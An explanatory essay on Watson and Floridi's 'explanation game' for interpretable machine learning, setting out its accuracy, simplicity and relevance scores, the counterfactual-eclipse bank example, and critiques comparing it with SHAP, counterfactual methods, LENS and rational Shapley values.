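# The Explanation Game: Watson and Floridi's Framework for Interpretable Machine Learning

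## What problem was the explanation game meant to solve?

Interpretable machine learning (iML), also called explainable AI, develops methods for helping people understand the outputs of trained models. It exists because many of the most accurate models are black boxes. A deep neural network may use millions of numerical parameters to turn an input into a label or a score, and nobody can work out the reason for the result by reading those numbers. A bank or hospital that relies on such a model often cannot tell a customer or patient why the model made its prediction.

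The explanation game is a theoretical framework for interpretable machine learning. In *The Explanation Game*, David S. Watson and Luciano Floridi, both then at the Oxford Internet Institute, describe an idealised exchange between Alice, who wants to understand a model's prediction, and Bob, who helps her by querying the model and building simpler versions of it. Their preprint is dated 26 December 2019, and the philosophy journal *Synthese* published the article online in 2020 and in print in 2021. Watson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining black box algorithms* (2021), also has a chapter on the game. Merrick and Taly wrote a different paper with the same main title.

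Watson and Floridi were responding to the complaint, made by Zachary Lipton in 2016 and by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim in 2017, that interpretable machine learning lacked a clearly specified aim. As they describe it, whether an explanation succeeds depends on the person who receives it, so success is hard or even impossible to define and measure. In practice, if two methods give different reasons for the same refused loan, researchers without a measure of success cannot say which method to prefer.

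Watson and Floridi accept that a good explanation for one person may be useless to another. But they argue that an explanation can still be scored for Alice once someone has written down what she believes, what she wants and the terms she thinks in.

### Three reasons to explain a model

One reason to explain a model's predictions is to audit the model, or check whether it treats people unfairly. Lenders use machine learning to evaluate loan applications, and a model that learns from biased records can automate the injustice in them. Watson and Floridi cite studies in which online advertisements for better-paid jobs went more often to men, and in which lenders used financial data to target poor communities. Auditors can't rule out such bias just by checking that race and gender aren't among a model's inputs, because a postal code can stand in for race.

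When Watson and Floridi wrote, legal scholars disagreed over whether the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since ruled that it does (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). The court said that handing over the algorithm is not enough, and that it may be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role that certain high-risk systems play in decisions, but only where other EU law does not already provide that right (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The Act's general application date was 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council delayed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026), so the right's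 effect before then is uncertain.

A second reason is to validate a model, or check that it works for the right reasons. Watson and Floridi give the example of an image classifier for farm animals that scored 100% on its training images, then mislabelled every horse in a later test. In the training data, only the horse pictures had a small watermark in the corner, and the classifier had come to rely on it instead of the animal. Watson and Floridi compare its correct answers to reading the right time off a clock that stopped exactly 24 hours earlier. Here the test showed that something was wrong, and a closer look found the cause. If the test pictures had also had the watermark, the error rate would not have revealed the problem, and only an explanation that pointed to the corner of the image could have done so.

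The last reason is discovery, which Watson and Floridi think researchers have neglected. Suppose a model uses molecular data to sort patients with a poorly understood disease into subtypes, and its predictions prove accurate. The model has picked up a signal that no human has noticed, and an explanation of its predictions might suggest what the signal is. Watson and Floridi cite as a precedent research from the early 2000s that linked patterns of gene activity to breast cancer outcomes and found a strong association between BRCA1 mutations and an aggressive form of the disease. However, those researchers found patterns directly in the data, using techniques such as clustering and survival analysis. Their success shows that such patterns exist and matter, but not that explaining a trained predictor is a good way to find them.

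Discovery, unlike auditing and validation, also depends on the assumption that the model predicts well because it has captured something real. An auditor wants to learn about the model, but a biologist wants to learn about the disease, and even a correct account of the model won't help with that if the assumption is false. The assumption can be false even when a model scores well, as it was for the horse classifier.

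### Should anyone explain black boxes at all?

Two objections, if sound, would make the whole project unnecessary or unwise. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin raised one of them in 2019, when she argued that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She thinks the common belief among researchers that a model must give up accuracy to become understandable rests on anecdote at best and on corporate secrecy at worst. Her argument, as Watson and Floridi reconstruct it, relies on what the statistician Leo Breiman called a Rashomon set, the many models that are built in very different ways but predict the same outcome nearly as well as the best one, say within 5%. If the set is large enough, Rudin expects it to contain at least one model that a person can understand. A court or hospital could then use that model without needing an imperfect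 explanation of another.

Watson and Floridi reply first with David Wolpert and William Macready's no-free-lunch theorem, which they summarise as saying that no method suits every problem. An interpretable model is therefore not guaranteed to be among the best for any given task. That is correct, but it does not answer Rudin, because the theorem applies equally to opaque models. Suppose a model must predict "yes" or "no" for three new cases, and all eight possible patterns of true answers are equally likely. Whatever the model predicts, it will get three cases right in one of the patterns, two right in three of them, one right in another three and none right in the last. The average is 1.5 out of 3, whether the predictions come from a readable rule, a deep network or a coin toss.

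The tie comes from giving every pattern the same weight, including patterns with no regularity. But in problems like predicting loan defaults or diagnosing disease, past cases carry information about new ones, which is why people train models on them. Rudin's claim is about problems like these, and the way to test it is to compare the best readable model with the best black box on each task. As Watson and Floridi note, the theorem gives black boxes no advantage either. Their reply supports only the modest point that Rudin cannot promise a good interpretable model in advance, and that people may still want a black box explained when it predicts better on an important task.

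Their other reply concerns secrecy. Firms use intellectual property rights to keep their models from outside scrutiny, and they could do the same with a model simple enough to print on a page. Watson and Floridi would like the law to let independent auditors inspect code under non-disclosure agreements. Until it does, they argue, outsiders will have to treat even a readable model as a black box. This reply works better than the first, but only as a reason for outsiders, such as journalists or campaign groups, to want explanation methods. The bank can read its own model, so it still has no reason to choose an opaque one, which is the choice Rudin was writing about.

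John Zerilli and colleagues objected in 2018 that the demand for explanations holds machines to a higher standard than people. Human decision-making is far from transparent, and people are bad at giving their true reasons, yet society accredits judges and doctors on their track record. On this view, it is unreasonable to insist that an accurate model also be intelligible, and doing so may cause harm if it keeps people from using a better service.

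Watson and Floridi agree with Zerilli and colleagues that human decisions are opaque, but they draw the opposite conclusion. Under current law it is very hard to prove that a person has discriminated, especially when the person denies it. They argue that with the right tools an investigator can find out what a model's decision depended on, so the double standard is "a welcome opportunity". This argument has merit, because an analyst can rerun a model thousands of times with one fact about a defendant changed, which nobody can do with a judge. But it shows that explaining models is worth doing, while Zerilli and colleagues were objecting to making it compulsory. Someone could accept the whole argument and still want a hospital to use an accurate diagnostic model that nobody can yet explain.

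### What the game borrows

Watson and Floridi assemble the game from existing parts. The first is supervised learning, in which an algorithm takes many examples, each an input paired with its true outcome, and produces a function *f* that predicts outcomes for new inputs. In the game, *f* is the target model, the one whose prediction Alice wants to understand. A loss function *L* puts a number on each error, and the average loss over a sample of *n* cases is the empirical risk:

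R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [L(f, z₁) + L(f, z₂) + … + L(f, zₙ)]

Each *z* is one case, consisting of an input and its outcome. If a wrong label has a loss of 1 and a right one a loss of 0, a model that makes 15 mistakes in 100 cases has an empirical risk of 0.15. The game applies the same measure to explanations by treating them as models that can be more or less wrong.

Judea Pearl and James Woodward explain causation in terms of interventions. Within a given model of a system, X causes Y if some change to X, with no other variable changed independently, would alter Y or the probabilities of its values. Woodward's "what if things had been different" questions, or w-questions, are about such changes. For example, would a bank have lent to an applicant if she had been wealthier, or older? Records of past applicants may not answer this, because the wealthy ones may also have been older. Changing her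 wealth while holding her age fixed separates the effects of the two.

Such questions are hard to answer about an economy or a human body. Watson and Floridi argue that they are much easier to answer about a trained model, because it is complete (nothing except its inputs affects its output), precise (the same input always gives the same output) and forthcoming (it returns an output for any well-formed query, usually quickly and with little computation). They admit that this has limits. An auditor who suspects that a model uses postal code as a proxy for race cannot test this by changing an applicant's race if race is not an input. The auditor must first estimate how race and postal code are related in the outside world, with the usual uncertainty.

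Secrecy is another limit. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS, a proprietary model that some US courts use to predict reoffending, it had to work backwards from a dataset of the model's predictions. Later studies of the same data disagreed about how far COMPAS relied on race. Watson and Floridi set this difficulty aside by assuming that players face no intellectual property restrictions. This assumption is hard to reconcile with their second reply to Rudin, because the secrecy that is supposed to make explanation methods necessary can also deprive Bob of the access he needs.

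Decision theory offers a way to judge whether an explanation is useful. The expected utility of an action is the average value of its possible results, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each one is. In Watson and Floridi's example, Jones is deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it is worth 1 if it rains and −1 if it stays dry, while leaving it at home is worth −2 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry. If Jones thinks the chance of rain is 50%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0 and leaving it has −1, so he should take it. If a forecast then puts the chance of rain at 10%, the expected utilities become −0.8 for taking it and −0.2 for leaving it, so he should leave it. Like the forecast, an explanation can change which action is best, for example for someone deciding whether to sue a bank.

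The remaining part is Floridi's own concept of a level of abstraction, which is the set of variables someone chooses to describe a system. A computer receives a handwritten digit as a grid of pixels, but a person who asks why the model read a "1" as a "7" will want an explanation in terms of strokes and edges. A geneticist may likewise prefer biological pathways to individual genes. An explanation at the wrong level may be correct and still not help its recipient understand.

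### Alice and Bob

The game has two players, Alice and Bob. Alice has a prediction that puzzles her, an alternative outcome she had expected or wanted, and a decision to make. Watson and Floridi assume that she is rational: her preferences are consistent, she revises her beliefs by the rules of probability, and she tries to choose the action with the highest expected utility. Bob has data on the model's inputs, and perhaps on other variables that interest Alice, and he can query the model at little or no cost. Watson and Floridi allow either player to be a group of people working with software, which makes the assumption that Alice is rational more plausible.

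Watson and Floridi treat the target model as part of the game's environment, along with the data. It simply returns an output when Bob supplies an input. Bob is Alice's "devoted accomplice", not her opponent. He wants her to be able to predict for herself, within some tolerable margin of error, how the model would treat cases close to her own. A real bank explaining its own refusal may be less committed to helping the applicant understand. Watson and Floridi leave that situation to future work, where they imagine a rival named Carol who competes with Bob to offer explanations that serve opposing interests, with Alice free to choose between them.

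## How is the game played, and how does it score an explanation?

Bob can help Alice because a trained model is easier to study than nature. Watson and Floridi attribute this to the model being complete, precise and forthcoming, but each of these properties has exceptions that make Bob's work harder.

Bob can find the effect of one input on the target model *f* by changing it and holding the others fixed, because a complete model's output depends only on its inputs. Unrecorded variables can't explain the result, as smoking might in a study that finds more heart attacks among coffee drinkers. Bob loses this advantage when Alice asks about something that isn't an input, such as race in the postal code example. He then also has to model society, which has hidden variables.

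Since a precise model always gives the same answer to the same question, Bob needs to ask each question only once. Models that predict by random sampling are the exceptions, such as those that use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which approximates a probability distribution by drawing many values from it. Two runs may give different answers, but the average of the draws becomes more stable as their number grows, so Bob can recover most of the precision by using more computation.

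If Bob can query *f* with any valid input, he could in principle try them all and record everything it does. In practice this is rarely possible, since even 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations. If a model's owner keeps it secret, as with COMPAS, Bob may not be able to query it at all.

### One round of the game

Watson and Floridi illustrate the game with a handwritten "1" that *f* misclassified as a "7". The task comes from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each a 28 by 28 grid of greyscale pixels. Alice begins by telling Bob which outcome she expected, because her expectation determines what counts as an answer. "It has no closed loops" may explain why *f* did not label the image "8" or "9", but not why *f* labelled it "7" instead of "1".

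Alice also tells Bob her level of abstraction, here curves and edges. She lists her possible actions (to deploy *f* or not), the possible causes of the error, how likely she thinks each cause is, and how good or bad each action would be under each cause. Bob chooses a loss function and a class of models to build from. He usually also chooses a kernel, a rule that gives more weight to cases close to Alice's. Without one, his explanation would cover the behaviour of *f* everywhere, without focusing on her image.

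Bob then creates a mapping, written ψ (psi), that translates the inputs and outputs of *f* into Alice's terms. Watson and Floridi call this perhaps the most consequential step in the game. The mapping reduces the ten possible output digits to two categories, "1" and "not 1", and the 784 input pixels to a much shorter list of strokes. It can also add variables that *f* never used, such as race, but Bob must then train an extra model on outside data to estimate them, and that model's errors will affect everything that follows.

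The mapping raises a difficulty that Watson and Floridi do not discuss. To check his explanation against *f*, Bob must translate strokes back into pixels, and their procedure uses the inverse of ψ to do this. But many images contain the same strokes, so a mapping that discards detail has no unique inverse. Bob has to choose which image should represent "the same digit with a shorter top stroke", and *f* may not give all the candidates the same label.

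Once he has a mapping, Bob queries *f* many times, translates the results and uses them to train his explanation model, *g*, which might be a linear model or a short list of if-then rules. Alice then asks w-questions, such as whether a horizontal line through the middle of the digit would change the label. Bob uses *g* to answer each one and reports its error rate. After enough questions, Alice has her own model, *h*, and can use it to predict the outputs of *g* without asking.

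Alice uses what she has learned to update her beliefs and choose an action. Suppose, as an invented example, she thinks that either the digit's unusually long top stroke or its slant caused the error. The long stroke is rare among the people whose writing *f* will process, so deploying *f* is worth 4 to her if the stroke is to blame. Many of them slant their digits, so deploying it is worth −6 if the slant is to blame. Not deploying it is worth 0 either way. If she thinks the two causes are equally likely, deploying *f* has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × (−6) = −1, so she should not deploy it. If the explanation raises her probability for the stroke to 80%, the expected utility becomes 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × (−6) = 2, so she should deploy it.

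The players can then try another explanation model or another mapping, or start a new round in which Alice changes what she told Bob at the start.

### The three scores

The most accurate explanation Bob can give may not help Alice. Watson and Floridi give the example of a network that has correctly labelled a photograph as a cat. The network has about a hundred layers with a million parameters each, and Bob explains the prediction by writing out the whole formula. His explanation meets Woodward's conditions for explaining an outcome. The formula is accurate, it gives the right output for the actual photograph, and it correctly predicts that the label would change if a dog replaced the cat. But it is the same black box that Alice started with. She could answer a w-question only by carrying out the network's computations herself, and that would give her another label she couldn't explain.

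The game therefore scores explanations on simplicity and relevance as well as accuracy. All three scores work like penalties, so lower is better, and the players set a limit for each, written ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃:

- *g* is ε₁-accurate if R_emp(g, Z_f) ≤ ε₁
- *g* is ε₂-simple if R_emp(h, Z_g) ≤ ε₂
- *g* is ε₃-relevant if −𝔼[u(a\*, C) | E] ≤ ε₃

In the first line, Z_f is a set of cases with the outputs *f* gives them, so the score is Bob's error about *f*. In the second, Z_g is a set of cases with the outputs of *g*, so the score is Alice's error about *g*. The third line is the expected utility of Alice's best action, a\*, given the possible causes C and the evidence E from the explanation, with the sign reversed so that lower is better. Watson and Floridi include this score because an explanation that misleads nobody may still leave out what Alice needs for her decision.

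The relevance limit needs more care than the other two because utilities have no natural zero, unlike error rates, which always run from 0 to 1. If Alice added 10 to every number in her utility table, her choices would stay the same, but every explanation would score 10 points higher for relevance. The limit is therefore meaningful only on Alice's own scale, and nobody can use it to compare her explanation with one given to another person.

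The definition of simplicity is unusual because it refers to Alice rather than to the explanation's form. Researchers more often measure an explanation's size. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) reviewed 362 publications that proposed automatic measures of explanation quality, and found 51 that measured size, for example by the depth of a decision tree, the number of rules or the number of relevant features. The argument for such measures is that people struggle with too much information, and that counting rules takes fewer resources than running experiments. But Dembinsky and colleagues treat size only as a proxy, and say that automatic scores cannot replace tests with people.

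The two approaches can disagree. Two rules about individual pixels are shorter than five rules about strokes, but Alice may find the five rules much easier to apply. Watson and Floridi would call the longer explanation simpler for her, which seems right if the purpose is for her to understand. On their view, an explanation has no single simplicity score that researchers could publish, because the score differs between people and depends on how many questions Alice asked before she stopped.

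### Choosing between explanations

The three scores often conflict. The following table gives invented scores for four explanations of the misread digit. The relevance scores continue the example above. Explanations A, B and D each raise Alice's probability for the long stroke to 80%, but C raises it only to 70%, at which deployment has an expected utility of 1.

| Explanation | Error of *g* about *f* | Error of *h* about *g* | Irrelevance |
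|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.30 | −2 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | −2 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 |
| D | 0.25 | 0 | −2 |

One explanation Pareto-dominates another if it is better on at least one score and no worse on the others. B dominates C because they are equally accurate and B is simpler and more relevant. No explanation dominates A, B or D, because A is the most accurate, D is the simplest, and B is simpler than A and more accurate than D. These three make up the Pareto frontier, and Alice can choose whichever of them suits her best.

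Watson and Floridi call an explanation satisfactory if it stays within all three limits. With limits of (0.15, 0.15, 0), only B is satisfactory. If Alice lowers the first limit, which is on error, to 0.08, no explanation is satisfactory, because A is the only one accurate enough and it is too complex. The players must then relax a limit or start a new round with different inputs. An explanation can be satisfactory without being on the frontier. For example, limits of (0.15, 0.25, 0) would make C satisfactory, even though B is better.

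Bob wants Alice to be able to predict *f*, but none of the scores directly measures how well she does this. The first two scores do limit her error, provided that both are misclassification rates and that Bob tests *g* on the same cases Alice uses to test *h*. Whenever Alice is wrong about *f*, either *g* was wrong about *f* or she was wrong about *g*, so her error rate for *f* can't exceed the sum of the two scores. That sum is 0.35 for A, 0.20 for B, 0.30 for C and 0.25 for D. Her error may be lower, because with only two possible labels her mistake about *g* can cancel out a mistake by *g*. B has the lowest bound, which gives Alice a reason to prefer it that the frontier alone does not.

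### Do the players always reach the frontier?

Watson and Floridi claim that, under three conditions, the players converge on a Pareto frontier with probability 1. Watson repeated the claim in his thesis, *Explaining black box algorithms*.

The first condition is that Bob and Alice both choose their models from classes of finite VC dimension. The VC dimension of a class is the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For example, straight lines have a VC dimension of three because they can divide three suitably placed points on a page into any two groups, but cannot do this for four points, however they are placed. When the dimension is finite, the error that the players measure on a sample approaches the true error as the sample grows.

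The second condition is that the effect of any change Alice asks about is identifiable, meaning the data and causal assumptions together allow only one answer. The third is that Alice is rational and updates her beliefs consistently, so she always has a best action. Watson and Floridi say that if all three hold, each round will end with an explanation nobody can improve without changing the inputs.

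Watson and Floridi argue for this in a paragraph of prose, without a formal proof. They describe the conditions as necessary and sufficient, but their argument addresses only sufficiency, and the first condition does not seem necessary. Bob can query *f* on as many new cases as he likes, so he can test a finished *g* on cases he did not use to train it. As he adds more of these cases, the misclassification rate he measures will approach the true rate, whatever class of models *g* came from.

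Sufficiency is also a problem. In the procedure, Bob trains *g* to minimise its error about *f* before Alice builds *h* and works out her best action. Suppose Bob's class of models contains only B, C and D from the table. B and C tie for the lowest error, so he could end up with C, although B dominates it. Accurate measurement would not prevent this, because his training ignores simplicity and relevance.

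If the class contains all four explanations, Bob will always find A. He could find B and D by limiting himself to, say, shorter lists of rules, but Watson and Floridi do not show how to choose such limits so that the rounds together reveal the whole frontier. They leave to future work an algorithm that would improve each score in turn until it converged. For now, the frontier is a good way to compare explanations the players already have, but the paper does not show that playing the game will find it.

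The claim about speed also comes with an exception. Watson and Floridi say in the abstract that the players converge in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. In the body of the paper, they say that a round takes polynomial time if every step in it does, but they make an exception for the choice of ψ. If *f* has *p* inputs, Bob could keep or drop each one, which gives 2^p possible mappings even before he considers combining inputs into strokes. That is about a million for 20 inputs, and a number with 237 digits for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image. Watson and Floridi accept that Bob can't search through them all and needs some way to narrow them down, which will depend on the context.

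They name this as the only step that might be NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm can always solve it in polynomial time. But training *g* can be NP-hard too. Even finding the linear classifier that makes the fewest mistakes is NP-hard in general, although linear classifiers with finitely many inputs have a finite VC dimension. Bob can use a faster method that finds a fairly good model, but then that model isn't guaranteed to have the lowest error.

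Later work on a simpler problem gives some idea of the difficulty. In *Locally Pareto-Optimal Interpretations for Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, Joshi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) search for decision trees that imitate a black box. They do not cite Watson and Floridi. They use only two scores, one for accuracy and one that rewards small trees and features the user prefers, so their method does not require testing Alice.

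Their program, ALPO, first spends a fixed amount of time on a heuristic search for good trees. It then uses a logic solver to look for a tree that dominates a candidate but beats it by no more than a set margin on each score. If the solver finds one, ALPO replaces the candidate with it and checks again. If not, the candidate is locally Pareto-optimal, though a much better tree may still exist outside the margins.

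Joshi and colleagues compared ALPO with Synplicate, an earlier tool that finds the whole frontier if it finishes. They limited the trees to fewer than six decision points and gave each program 20 minutes. Synplicate finished on two of the four main test problems, where ALPO's initial search found eight of the twelve points on the frontier. Synplicate found no points on the other two problems. ALPO produced at least four trees for each, and confirmed two of them as locally optimal.

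These results suggest that finding the whole frontier can be impractical even with two scores, very small trees and no human in the loop, though they don't rule out a faster method. A local guarantee is a more realistic goal, and Bob could adopt it for accuracy and size. Extending it to the game's own scores would be harder, because the solver would need a formula for how well Alice will understand each tree and what she will do as a result.

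### Does the game ask too much of Alice?

Watson and Floridi consider the objection that their game is too idealised, because someone who could do everything it requires might not need much help with a black box. Alice has to supply an alternative outcome, a level of abstraction, lists of actions and possible causes, a probability for each cause and a full set of utilities. She must then update her beliefs and maximise expected utility without error.

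Watson and Floridi reply that idealisations are useful in other fields. Physicists reason about frictionless planes and geneticists about infinite populations, although neither exists. People who ask for explanations also often do know what they expected and what they might do next. A rejected loan applicant may ask because she suspects discrimination and is thinking of suing. Her probabilities and utilities will be vaguer, but they say rough values are enough to start with, and the players can refine them from round to round.

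This is a reasonable defence of the game as a way to think about explanations, but it supports the convergence claim less well, because that claim holds only while the inputs stay fixed. If Alice revises her utilities after every round, the relevance scores change and the players face a new frontier each time. The comparison with physics is also incomplete. Physicists can add friction back into their calculations and measure the difference, but Watson and Floridi do not work out how far the scores would shift if Alice's probabilities were somewhat wrong.

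Their other reply is that each player can be a team of people and software. This helps with the rationality assumption but creates a problem for the simplicity score. If Alice's software can store a copy of the hundred-layer network, then *h* can be identical to *g*, and *g* to *f*. Both errors would be zero, and the explanation that Watson and Floridi rejected as useless would count as perfectly accurate and perfectly simple. To avoid this, they would have to restrict *h* to what the people on Alice's team can predict for themselves. The game allows this restriction, since Alice's class of models is one of its inputs, but the players would first need to find out what people can predict.

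## Why is an accurate and simple explanation not enough?

Watson and Floridi use the example of a bad bank to show why the game also scores relevance. The bank lends to anyone who is white or wealthy. The law where it operates protects race but not wealth. Alice, who is Black and poor, asks why the bank refused her, and it cites her finances. It could have cited her race just as accurately.

| Applicant | Bank's decision | Prediction if wealth is the reason | Prediction if race is the reason |
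|---|---|---|---|
| White and wealthy | Lend | Lend | Lend |
| White and poor | Lend | Refuse (wrong) | Lend |
| Black and wealthy | Lend | Lend | Refuse (wrong) |
| Black and poor (Alice) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

If the four kinds of applicant are equally common, each explanation has an error of 0.25. Alice can apply either one without making a mistake, so they are also equally simple.

Alice wants to know whether to sue. Suing is worth 5 to her if race was the cause and −1 if wealth was, while not suing is worth 0 either way. She begins by thinking the two causes equally likely. Watson and Floridi stipulate that whichever explanation she hears will raise her probability for that cause to 90%. The expected utility of suing is then:

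- after the wealth explanation, 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 5 = −0.4
- after the race explanation, 0.1 × (−1) + 0.9 × 5 = 4.4

Her best action after the bank's wealth explanation is not to sue, which is worth 0, but after the race explanation it is to sue, which is worth 4.4. The race explanation is therefore more relevant, and since it is no less accurate or simple, it Pareto-dominates the bank's.

An accurate and simple explanation can hide another that matters more to the person asking. Watson and Floridi call this problem counterfactual eclipse and think it is most serious in audits. A bank could keep a racist lending policy for years if every Black applicant it refused also had a shortcoming unrelated to race.

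### Would existing methods hide the race explanation?

According to Watson and Floridi, every major method in use when they wrote fails this "eclipsing test", because none considers what the user wants. They discuss four kinds. LIME generates random cases near the one in question and fits a simple linear model to the target model's outputs on those cases. SHAP divides a prediction among the inputs, using a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a cooperative game. Rule lists describe a model's behaviour as a series of if-then statements. Counterfactual methods look for a small change to the input that would alter the output.

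SHAP would show Alice that race counted as much as wealth, even though none of these methods uses her utilities. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that input becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known. If a refusal counts as 1 and a loan as 0, the expected output is 0.25 before anything is known about Alice, since the bank refuses one kind of applicant in four. Learning that she is poor raises it to 0.5, and then learning that she is Black raises it to 1. In this order wealth contributes 0.25 and race 0.5. In the opposite order the contributions swap, so each averages 0.375.

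This equal split depends on the cases used for comparison. In a 2019 paper also titled "The Explanation Game", Merrick and Taly study an invented model with the same structure, which recommends hiring a furniture mover only if the applicant is male and a good lifter. In their data, nine applicants in ten are men. For a man who lifts well, a common version of SHAP called KernelSHAP gives 0.45 to lifting and only 0.05 to being male, because being male hardly distinguishes him from the other applicants. If every possible applicant has equal weight, each input gets 0.375. SHAP can therefore nearly eclipse an input when the comparison cases are poorly chosen, but choosing better ones fixes this without any information about utilities.

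Watson and Floridi also object that neither LIME nor SHAP lets users specify a contrast class, the alternative outcomes they want to compare with their own. By default, both methods explain why a prediction differs from the average. Someone with an average credit score therefore can't use them to ask why it wasn't better.

Watson and Floridi are right about SHAP's default but wrong about what SHAP can do. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* appeared in June 2019, six months before their preprint. In September, Merrick and Taly argued that the person asking should choose the comparison cases. A student who wants to know why an essay got a B+, for example, should compare it with essays that got an A−.

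Merrick and Taly tried this on a model that predicts whether borrowers will default. The model gave a rejected applicant a score of 0.28. When they compared the applicant with everyone in the data, credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio all received attributions of 0.00. When they compared the applicant only with accepted applicants, the attributions rose to 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts remained the largest factor, but the standard comparison with everyone would have made it seem that the other three played no part.

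Watson and Floridi's description of counterfactual methods contains another mistake. They say that Sandra Wachter and her co-authors find counterfactuals with generative adversarial networks, which are pairs of neural networks trained against each other, one to produce artificial data and the other to detect it. In fact Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, keep the trained model fixed and search for a new input x′ that minimises

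λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large if the model's output for x′ is far from the desired output y′. The second is the distance between x′ and the original input x. Wachter and colleagues increase λ, the weight of the first term, until the output is close enough to the target. They use ADAM, a standard algorithm for training neural networks, and report that the choice of algorithm matters little. The mistake may come from their comparison of counterfactuals with "adversarial perturbations", tiny changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency* (Watson, Gultchin and colleagues, 2021) and *Rational Shapley Values* (Watson, 2022) repeat the claim. The mistake does not affect the argument about eclipse.

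Wachter and colleagues had already seen the danger, and this does affect that argument. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, because it describes only some of the facts the decision depended on. They recommend giving people several different counterfactuals. The bank would then have to tell Alice both that it would have lent to her if she had been wealthy and that it would have lent to her if she had been white. Both statements are exactly true, and Alice could hear them without revealing her plans.

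### Does the relevance score measure usefulness?

Watson and Floridi do not calculate what suing was worth to Alice before she heard any explanation. At even odds it was worth 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 5 = 2, so she would already have sued. The race explanation makes her more confident but doesn't change her decision. The wealth explanation changes her decision but gets a lower score. The relevance score measures how well Alice expects things to turn out rather than how much an explanation helped her decide. Similarly, a patient would give a higher score to a report that she is healthy than to one that she has a treatable disease, although only the second would lead her to seek treatment.

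The usual measure of usefulness in decision theory is the value of information, or how much better a person can expect to do by receiving a signal before choosing. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply it to explanations. Suppose Alice is equally likely to hear either of the two explanations. Half the time she will drop the case, which is worth 0, and half the time she will sue, which is worth 4.4. Without an explanation she would sue anyway and expect 2. The value of the information is therefore

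0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4.4 − 2 = 0.2

All of this gain comes from the wealth explanation. Given that explanation, she would expect to lose 0.4 by pursuing the case, so she drops it.

Race affected the bank's decision about Alice, since the bank would have lent to a poor white applicant. If a court would uphold her claim on that ground, suing would be worth 5 to her, but the bank's answer has persuaded her not to sue. Watson and Floridi are therefore right that the race explanation is better for her, but their relevance score does not capture the reason. It uses her beliefs after hearing the explanation, so an explanation that made her more confident of winning would score higher even if it were false. Only the accuracy score might detect that it was false. Guo and colleagues avoid this problem by using cases in which the truth is known and scoring each decision by how well it turns out.

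The eclipse also depends on Bob being limited to explanations that mention a single feature. "The bank refused you because you are neither white nor wealthy" has no error, and Alice could apply it as easily as the other two. She would also learn from it that race made a difference.

Another problem is that Alice's probabilities for race and wealth add up to 1, as if only one of them could have caused the refusal, when changing either would have got her the loan. If she hears both explanations and treats them as independent evidence, one multiplies the odds that race was the cause by nine and the other divides them by nine, so she ends up back at 50%. But she has learned that both features mattered, so she should be certain that race did.

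Watson and Floridi could best reply that real models are too complex to describe in full. A lending model may have hundreds of interacting inputs, and a complete list of counterfactuals would be too long to read. Someone has to decide what to leave out, and a bank with something to hide will leave out race. This is a good reason to let Alice's interests guide the selection, but a weaker reason to use her expected utility. If she wants to know whether race made a difference, Bob can test that directly and report the answer, whether or not it encourages her to sue.

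### Putting relevance into software

Watson has since helped develop two methods that adapt explanations to the person asking. He developed the earlier one, LENS, with Floridi, Taly and others. The user chooses a context, which is the distribution of cases on which LENS tests possible explanations. A refused applicant might choose successful applicants, for instance. The user also ranks the possible explanations, perhaps preferring those with fewer conditions or those that call for changes that are easier to make.

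LENS then calculates two probabilities for each condition. Sufficiency is how often the outcome occurs among cases that meet the condition, and necessity is how often the condition is met among cases with the outcome. The program lists the conditions whose sufficiency reaches a chosen threshold, leaving out any condition if the user prefers another that also reaches the threshold.

In the bank example, being poor and being Black each have a sufficiency of only 0.5 for refusal, but being both has a sufficiency of 1. Being white and being wealthy each have a sufficiency of 1 for getting a loan. With a threshold of 0.9, LENS would report "poor and Black" as the explanation of the refusal, and would list both "white" and "wealthy" as ways to get a loan. It would therefore pass the eclipsing test without any information about Alice's probabilities or utilities.

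In an experiment on 100 credit cases, also with a threshold of 0.9, LENS always met the threshold, while an earlier rule-based method called Anchors missed it in 14% of cases. But LENS has to consider every combination of inputs, which is impractical when there are many. Watson and colleagues suggest first combining the inputs into a few meaningful groups, as they did when they divided emails into parts such as the sender and the subject line.

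The later method, rational Shapley values, is closer to the original game. The user proposes several groups of comparison cases. For each group, the program calculates Shapley values, uses them to update the user's beliefs, and works out the expected utility of the user's best action. It returns the Shapley values that give the highest expected utility, so it uses the relevance score to choose the explanation.

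Watson illustrates the method with a loan applicant called Ruth, whose predicted chance of success is 0.73 when the bank requires 0.74. The average is 0.70, so ordinary Shapley values would explain why Ruth did slightly better than average, which does not help someone who narrowly missed the threshold. When Watson compares her with successful applicants who share her demographic characteristics, the long repayment period counts against her and the size of the loan counts slightly in her favour. This is useful, but it comes from choosing a sensible comparison group, which Merrick and Taly had already shown how to do without utilities.

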